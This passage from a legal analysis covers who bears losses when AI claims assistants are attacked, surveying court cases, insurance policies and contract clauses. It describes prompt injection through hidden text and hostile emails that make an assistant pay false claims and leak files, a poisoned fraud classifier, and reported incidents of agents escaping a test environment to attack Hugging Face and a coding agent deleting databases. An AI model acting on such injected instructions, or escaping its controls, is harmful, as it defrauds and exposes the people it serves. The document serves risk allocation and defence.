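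*Prompt Injection Hacking*, a survey by the lawyers Bush and Gray, includes two disputes that involve prompt injection. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers R$84,000, about $16,500, for hiding white text in a petition to influence the court's AI tool. The tool detected the text, so the court punished an attempt that had caused no loss. In the US, the medical information company OpenEvidence accused a competitor, Doximity, of using prompts to extract its trade secrets. OpenEvidence later dropped the trade secret claim and relied on unauthorised access and other grounds. By July 2026 the case was on hold for mediation. Both cases concern the attacker's liability, so neither tests a provider's disclaimer.

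A copyright case comes closer to the argument about inputs. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable to GEMA, a German music rights society, because ChatGPT had memorised song lyrics and reproduced them in response to simple prompts. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what their prompts produced, though the judgment was open to appeal. The case concerned training-data extraction, but the prompts came from people testing for copyright infringement, and no customer contract was at issue.

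The best-known case about a chatbot's mistakes is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

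The Air Canada decision was final, but it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose rulings do not bind other courts. The case involved no attacker, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so a careful company that fell victim to a new kind of injection might have a defence. The tribunal also did not decide whether a contract could exclude liability for a chatbot, because Air Canada relied on its terms without producing them. The case mainly suggests that an insurer using an assistant would have to answer to a claimant whom the assistant misled. Whether the insurer could then recover from the provider is a separate question.

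On 28 May 2026, a German regional court ruled on a case about Google's AI Overviews, which had linked a publishing house to subscription scams run by unrelated companies (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google alone controls the system and the summary contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It rejected Google's argument that users knew to check the links, reasoning that the chance to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it.

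The ruling is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026) and awarded no damages. Google announced an appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Within days, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition dispute, declining to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements (Grunecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026).

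An attacker could cause a similar false summary by planting instructions on a web page. The Munich court's reasoning would then fit less well, because Google could point out that the accusation appeared word for word in a source and that a stranger had put it there. The victim could reply that Google still chose to present it as an answer. The court also relied on the publisher's warning to Google and on Google's ability to check the summary against its sources, and both points could apply equally after an attack.

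In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Schneier (2026) concludes from the Munich and Air Canada rulings that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. This would protect claimants well, but it would not help the insurer shift its loss to the provider, because the insurer is the deployer. Some courts may let victims sue the provider directly. PYMNTS describes a case in which an American court allowed job applicants' discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screened applicants for employers, without establishing that Workday was liable.

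The lawsuits against OpenAI are at an even earlier stage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked for the agents' records and $100 million worth of computing power but did not sue at the time, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in a complaint dated 29 September, accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

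California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations in either case.

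Neither suit alleges that an outsider hijacked the agents, and neither involves a customer who accepted a disclaimer. The nonprofit's case may still matter for prompt injection because it relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Under that law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law allows other defences, including evidence about causation and other people's fault, so after an injection a provider could still blame the attacker, or blame the insurer for granting too much access.

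### Which insurance policy might pay

The insurer also buys insurance for itself, from companies called underwriters. Several policies could apply to an attack on the claims assistant, but each covers a different part of the loss.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Possible use after an attack | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Security failures and data breaches | Costs of a leak of claimants' data | Whether anyone gained unauthorised access |
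| Crime | Theft and payment fraud | The 300 false payments | Whether tricking software counts as tricking an employee |
| Errors and omissions (E&O) | Lapses in professional services | The provider's debt to the insurer | An exclusion for AI |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | Wrongful acts by a company's leaders | A shareholders' suit over poor oversight | An exclusion for AI |
| General liability | Injury, property damage and some privacy claims | A claim over private facts that the assistant published | An exclusion for generative AI |

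In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, released its first general liability exclusions for generative AI. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026), an opinion piece by the co-founder of Truscott, describes the main form, CG 40 47, which removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by AI. Underwriters can choose whether to add it. General liability policies rarely cover fraudulent payments or stolen data anyway, so the exclusion affects losses from these four attacks less than its breadth suggests.

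The changes to errors and omissions (E&O) and directors and officers (D&O) cover could matter more. Salangsang reports that large underwriters have asked regulators to approve exclusions for any claim arising from the use of AI in any form. A provider whose policy contained this exclusion would have to pay such claims from its own funds.

Leading cyber underwriters now add wording confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. But the limit for AI claims can be much lower than the policy's main limit, such as $500,000 on a $5 million policy.

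Cyber policies also tend to be written for cases where an intruder got in. In April 2026 a coding agent with valid credentials deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS, with no attacker involved. Salangsang doubts that ordinary cyber wording would cover such an event. Prompt injection falls between this and a conventional break-in, because there is an attacker but the assistant searches the files with access that the insurer gave it. Membership inference may be even harder to fit within that wording, because the attacker can do everything through permitted queries.

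The timing of data poisoning can affect whether insurance covers it. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, explains that E&O and D&O policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, and that some exclude conduct before a set "retroactive date". Suppose the provider trained the fraud classifier on poisoned records in 2024, then bought a policy with a retroactive date of January 2026. If the insurer using the classifier discovered the backdoor in 2027 and made a claim against the provider, the policy might not cover it, even though the provider had insurance both when it made the mistake and when the claim arrived.

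A company can also lose its cover because of what it tells its underwriter. Bush and Gray report that underwriters have started asking about AI governance at renewal, and Halbreich warns that the answers can become warranties. If the insurer told its underwriter that a person reviews every payment, but small payments went through automatically, the underwriter could use that answer to reject the insurer's claim for the 300 false payments.

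### When the contract and the policy both exclude the loss

In the earlier example, an attack cost the insurer $3 million. If its cyber policy would in principle cover the whole loss and has no deductible, the results under different terms are:

| Contract | Cyber policy | Provider pays | Underwriter pays | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | $5 million limit | $200,000 | $2,800,000 | Nothing |
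| Cap of one year's fees | $500,000 limit for AI | $200,000 | $500,000 | $2,300,000 |
| Valid disclaimer | $500,000 limit for AI | Nothing | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Valid disclaimer | AI excluded | Nothing | Nothing | $3,000,000 |

The first row is optimistic, because most of the loss is lost business, and policies often limit cover for damage to reputation. The second row assumes that the insurer keeps the provider's $200,000. An insurer that has paid a claim normally takes over the customer's rights against whoever was at fault, and a cap or disclaimer limits those rights too. The insurer therefore has a reason to ask what the customer has signed before setting the premium.

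The gap is widest when one flaw affects many companies at once. Some underwriters exclude events in which a single AI failure harms many of their customers. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Providers give a similar reason for limiting their own liability, so losses from a mass attack are the most likely to fall on the customer under both the contract and the insurance policy.

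Striking out the disclaimer might not close this gap. A provider that owed all 500 customers three years' revenue, as in the earlier example, could go bankrupt before paying most of them unless it had its own insurance.

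## Terms a customer can ask for and what they are worth

A customer that wants its provider to carry more of these losses has to negotiate before it signs or renews. In July 2026 the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US trade body, published *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), a set of model clauses for companies that buy AI. Six of the nine authors work for large companies such as Caterpillar and Capital One. The toolkit gives an opening position for each topic and often a weaker fallback that a provider is more likely to accept.

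### What counts as an incident

The toolkit defines an "AI Security Incident" as any AI-specific security incident affecting the service or the model. Its examples include prompt injection, attempts at model inversion or extraction, unauthorised access to embeddings or fine-tuning data, and output that reproduces personal data. Data poisoning and membership inference are not listed, but the list ends with the catch-all "other attacks targeting AI-specific attack surfaces".

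Those words probably cover poisoning, because a drafting note lists fine-tuning pipelines among the new attack surfaces. The provider could still object that the fraud ring only sent ordinary claims to the insurer and never touched the provider's systems. Membership inference is harder to fit under them, because it relies on permitted queries and the provider could deny that it affects the model. The insurer could reply that model inversion, which is on the list, can work the same way. That is a good argument, but it would be simpler to add poisoning and membership inference to the list before signing.

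The definition of inputs also needs care. The toolkit limits them to what the customer and its authorised users submit, which leaves room to argue that a stranger's email is not the insurer's input. *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, a template by Lutz, Rubin and colleagues prepared with an American Bar Association task force, defines inputs as everything the system receives from outside. Such a broad definition would hurt the customer under terms like Docker's, but in this template it hurts the provider, which promises that inputs are accurate and truthful. Read literally, that promise would put the provider in breach whenever a claimant lied, so few providers would sign it.

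### The duties in the toolkit

The provider must run a written security programme "reasonably designed" to protect against risks that include prompt injection, model inversion and leakage from embeddings. It must also filter inputs and outputs, and keep logs good enough for a forensic investigation. These duties do not fit an agent perfectly. The least-privilege clause mostly covers people's accounts and job functions, so it may not stop the assistant from searching every claimant's file. The logging clause covers access to customer data, but it is unclear whether it also covers the web pages an agent reads or the full input the model received.

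Under the opening position, the provider must report an actual or suspected incident within 24 hours of discovering it. The fallback allows 72 hours from the provider's confirmation, and the later starting point matters more than the extra two days. If the provider suspects a leak on 1 March and confirms it on 15 March, it must tell the insurer by 2 March under the opening position and by 18 March under the fallback. Bridge and colleagues advise customers who accept the fallback to insist on a preliminary warning as soon as the provider suspects something. Neither version clearly covers a flaw that researchers have reported but nobody has exploited, such as EchoLeak before Microsoft repaired it. The insurer could ask for notice of serious flaws too, so that it can switch off the affected feature.

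The customer may audit the provider once a year and again after an incident. It can interview staff and see summaries of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. It also receives the provider's SOC 2 report, an independent auditor's assessment of its security controls. Bridge and colleagues caution that these reports may not cover AI-specific risks.

The provider may not train on the customer's data, even after anonymising it, unless the customer requests fine-tuning in writing and only that customer can use the result. The provider must delete the data, including embeddings and logs, within 30 days of a request or the end of the contract, and has up to 90 more days for backups. The clause relies on the training ban to keep the data out of a model's weights and does not require deletion from them, which Bridge and colleagues consider generally infeasible. A separate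 clause requires the provider to certify that, after the contract ends, it has destroyed the version fine-tuned on the insurer's 50,000 claims. The insurer should copy the logs before it asks for deletion, because they may contain evidence of an attack it has not yet discovered.

These duties affect who pays because of an exception in the liability clause. The customer is responsible for its inputs and its use of outputs, except to the extent that the consequences arise from the provider's breach of contract. If the provider promised to filter incoming text and never did, it cannot escape liability by pointing out that the hostile email came through the insurer's mailbox. The fallback drops this exception, and Bridge and colleagues warn that this arguably excuses the provider even when the provider breaks an express promise.

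The same exception should be clearer in the customer's indemnity. The words about the provider's breach come at the end of a list and might apply only to the last item, other people's use of the outputs. A lawsuit over a leaked file could fall under an earlier item, claims arising from the customer's inputs, and the exception might not cover it. Moving the exception to the start of the sentence would make clear that it applies to every item.

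### What a higher cap adds

The toolkit discusses liability caps only for intellectual property claims, so a breach of its security duties would normally fall under the general cap in the main contract. The usual compromise is a "super cap", which Mondaq's *Deeper Dive* describes as a limit above the general cap but short of unlimited liability. The parties can set it as a multiple of fees, a fixed sum or the amount of the provider's insurance. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) suggests super caps for data breaches and harm to third parties, among other losses.

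A higher cap may achieve little if the exclusion of consequential loss stays in place. In the earlier $3 million example, $600,000 went on false payments and the rest was lost business. If the provider is liable, the most the insurer can recover is:

| Cap for security failures | Consequential loss excluded | Exclusion lifted |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees, $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Two years' fees, $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
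| Five years' fees, $1 million | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Provider's insurance, $5 million | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |

National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends stating who pays for notices and credit monitoring after a breach. Otherwise, lawyers can argue for months about whether the cost of notifying claimants is a direct loss.

The higher cap also has a price. Suppose the contract lifts the exclusion and the provider has a 1% chance each year of being liable for the $3 million loss. Raising the cap from $200,000 to $1 million then adds $8,000 a year to the provider's expected costs, or 4% of the insurer's fee. The provider would probably charge more than that, because one flaw could trigger many such claims at once.

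### Promises that someone can check

A promise to "prevent" prompt injection is poor evidence that a product is secure. No provider can keep it against every attack, so one that signs may be relying on the liability cap to limit the cost of breaking it. The promise would still have some legal value, because the insurer would only have to prove that an injection succeeded, not that the provider was careless. A provider could meet a softer promise, of measures "designed to prevent" injection, with a filter that fails.

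Terms tied to evidence are more informative:

| Risk | Term | How the insurer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A maximum breach rate in a specified test | An independent tester attacks the insurer's own configuration |
| Data poisoning | Provenance records and a list of the data used for each model version | An auditor compares file hashes with the insurer's dated copy |
| Membership inference | A stated ε and δ for each claimant | An expert recalculates them from the training settings and runs an attack on withheld claims |
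| Inversion or extraction from stored text | Deletion of embeddings along with their source documents | An auditor searches the index for ten deleted claims |
| Any attack | Logs of inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and model versions | The insurer picks an old payment and asks the provider to reconstruct it |

An injection test result means little unless the contract specifies the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the breach rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. A provider could truthfully quote the coding result to an insurer whose assistant operates a computer through its screen.

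The test also has to include enough scenarios. Showing with 95% confidence that the true breach rate per scenario is below 1% takes 299 independent scenarios without a breach. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successes across 129 browser scenarios, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at the same confidence level. A real attacker may also try something unlike any of the scenarios.

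Provenance records are easier to get for the insurer's claims than for the developer's web data. Bridge and colleagues note that providers may not have documented where all their training data came from, especially for older models. But their draft requires the provider to identify the underlying model and report changes to it, so the insurer could at least find out whether a newly discovered backdoor affected its assistant.

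A deletion certificate is weaker evidence than a search of the index, because the officer who signs it may not know about a forgotten copy. An index search can't find copies stored elsewhere, but it can catch the common mistake of deleting a document and leaving its embedding behind.

### A clause in which the loss follows control

Suppose the insurer's contract follows Docker's, so everything the assistant does counts as the insurer's own act. The insurer could propose this instead:

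1. Text written by outsiders is not the customer's input when the parties decide who bears a loss, even if the customer's systems passed it on.
2. Each party bears a loss to the extent that it results from that party's failure to maintain its measures in the schedule. The provider answers for the model developer and its other suppliers.
3. If both parties' failures contributed, they share the loss in proportion.
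4. If neither party failed, the customer bears the loss.
5. If a party cannot produce the records that the schedule requires, the arbitrator will presume that it did not maintain the measure concerned.
6. The provider owes at most $1 million a year under this clause. False payments, investigation costs, notices to claimants and compensation owed to them all count as direct losses.
7. This clause overrides every other cap, disclaimer and indemnity in the contract.

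The schedule would require the provider to restrict each search to the sender's own file, screen fine-tuning records for suspicious shared phrases, and keep full logs for two years. The insurer would have to keep a daily payment limit of $20,000 and supply no more than five training records per bank account.

In one dispute, hidden instructions in emails make the assistant pay $600,000 in false claims in a single day and send out other claimants' files. The leak costs $500,000 in notices and compensation. The provider blames the insurer's mailbox, and the insurer blames the model. The logs show that a software update had removed the search restriction, so the provider pays the $500,000. They also show that the insurer had switched off its daily limit to clear a backlog. The limit would have stopped the false payments at $20,000, so the insurer bears the remaining $580,000 because of its own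 failure. It also bears the first $20,000, because neither party's failure caused that loss. Under its old contract, the insurer might have had to bear the whole $1.1 million.

The other dispute concerns the fraud ring's poisoned records, which let $400,000 of false claims through. The provider argues that every planted record came from the insurer. The insurer's files show that the 60 claims came from three bank accounts, 20 from each, so the insurer broke the limit of five. The provider has no record of screening the data, so the arbitrator presumes that it did not. If the arbitrator decides that the two failures contributed equally, each side bears $200,000. The clause leaves that split to the arbitrator's judgement. The parties could instead agree on equal shares in advance, which would make disputes cheaper but would treat a small lapse like a serious one.

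This wording also covers what triggers a super cap and how to assess fault, two points that JD Supra lists for negotiating one. Its main weakness is that the schedule will go out of date as attacks change, so the parties would need to review it at least once a year.

### What providers will object to

Bridge and colleagues tell customers to expect resistance to almost all of these duties. Providers may offer "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of specific controls, or SOC 2 compliance instead of commitments on prompt injection and model inversion. They may replace audits with summary reports, lengthen the notice period, and decline to guarantee that customers' data stays separate in a shared model.

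Some of this resistance is reasonable. The toolkit's definition includes attempts, so a provider that blocks thousands of injections a day might have to report each one within 24 hours, and customers would miss the serious warnings. Limiting notice to successful attacks, whether confirmed or credibly suspected, and serious unpatched flaws would be better for both sides. Audits can disrupt a provider's work and expose other customers' information. Bridge and colleagues suggest joint audits by several customers, or an independent auditor bound to secrecy.

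A provider with 500 customers can't maintain 500 different schedules, but it could offer one standard schedule with settings for payment limits and approvals. It has good reason to resist the toolkit's clause letting a customer keep a chosen model version for 12 months, since that could leave the customer on a model that is easier to attack. An exception for security updates would solve most of this problem.

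The strongest objection to a $1 million super cap is that one shared flaw could lead to claims from every customer at once. If all 500 customers had that cap, the provider could owe $500 million, or five years' revenue. The provider might therefore accept the higher cap only with a limit on its total liability per event, such as $50 million. If an attack then affected all 500 customers, they would receive at most $100,000 each on average. That is less than they would receive under a general cap of one year's fees, if the provider could pay all those claims in full.

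Norton Rose Fulbright's *Liability 101* notes that cloud providers may in turn insist on uncapped liability from customers whose uploaded data infringes someone's rights or breaks the law. An insurer that agrees to this should make sure the data it uploads does not include strangers' emails.

### Which customers get such terms

The best evidence on negotiated caps predates most AI contracts. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) compared 880 vendors' standard forms with 289 negotiated agreements for low-risk IT services under US law. Separate, usually higher caps for particular claims appeared in about 6% of the vendors' forms and 32% of the negotiated agreements. They most often covered data, confidentiality and indemnities. Unlimited liability was much harder to win, since almost 93% of the negotiated agreements had a cap. This suggests that asking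 for a higher cap is worthwhile, though customers able to negotiate at all may also be the most likely to succeed.

Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on 16,140 signed agreements, including cloud contracts, based on the company's free templates. In the year to June 2026, 96% of the cloud contracts capped liability at one times fees. Only 6.9% had a higher cap for any claim, and 3.8% had one for privacy and security breaches, down from 4.6% in 2024. These figures are less encouraging than the 2022 data, but they do not show that customers now get worse terms, because these customers did not necessarily negotiate and companies that use free templates are probably smaller than those behind the 2022 data.

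Customers have had more success keeping their data out of training. The share of contracts that ban AI training on customer data rose from under 1% in 2024 to 14% in 2026. A founder of the AI company Lorikeet told Common Paper that legal teams at complex and regulated businesses had become noticeably more sophisticated about these clauses. Banks and insurers have a further advantage because they can credibly cite their own legal duties when refusing a contract that doesn't provide for logs or timely notice.

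No comparable figures seem to exist for injection tests, a stated ε or notice of AI incidents. TermScout, which supplied the 2022 data, explains in *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* that it does not yet score AI-specific security clauses because market practice has not settled. The trend does not clearly favour customers either. Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* (2026) argues that large software vendors are changing how much leverage buyers have.

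The insurer accounts for 0.2% of its provider's revenue, so it is unlikely to get everything in the redrafted clause. Its best time to negotiate is before signing or renewal. Common Paper found that 87% of cloud contracts renew automatically. Stopping the renewal usually requires 30 days' notice, so an insurer that raises the subject a week before the renewal date may have to wait another year. If the provider refuses a higher cap, the insurer should still press for logs, notice of serious flaws and narrow permission settings. These cost the provider less than open-ended liability, and they would help the insurer limit an attack or prove gross negligence afterwards.
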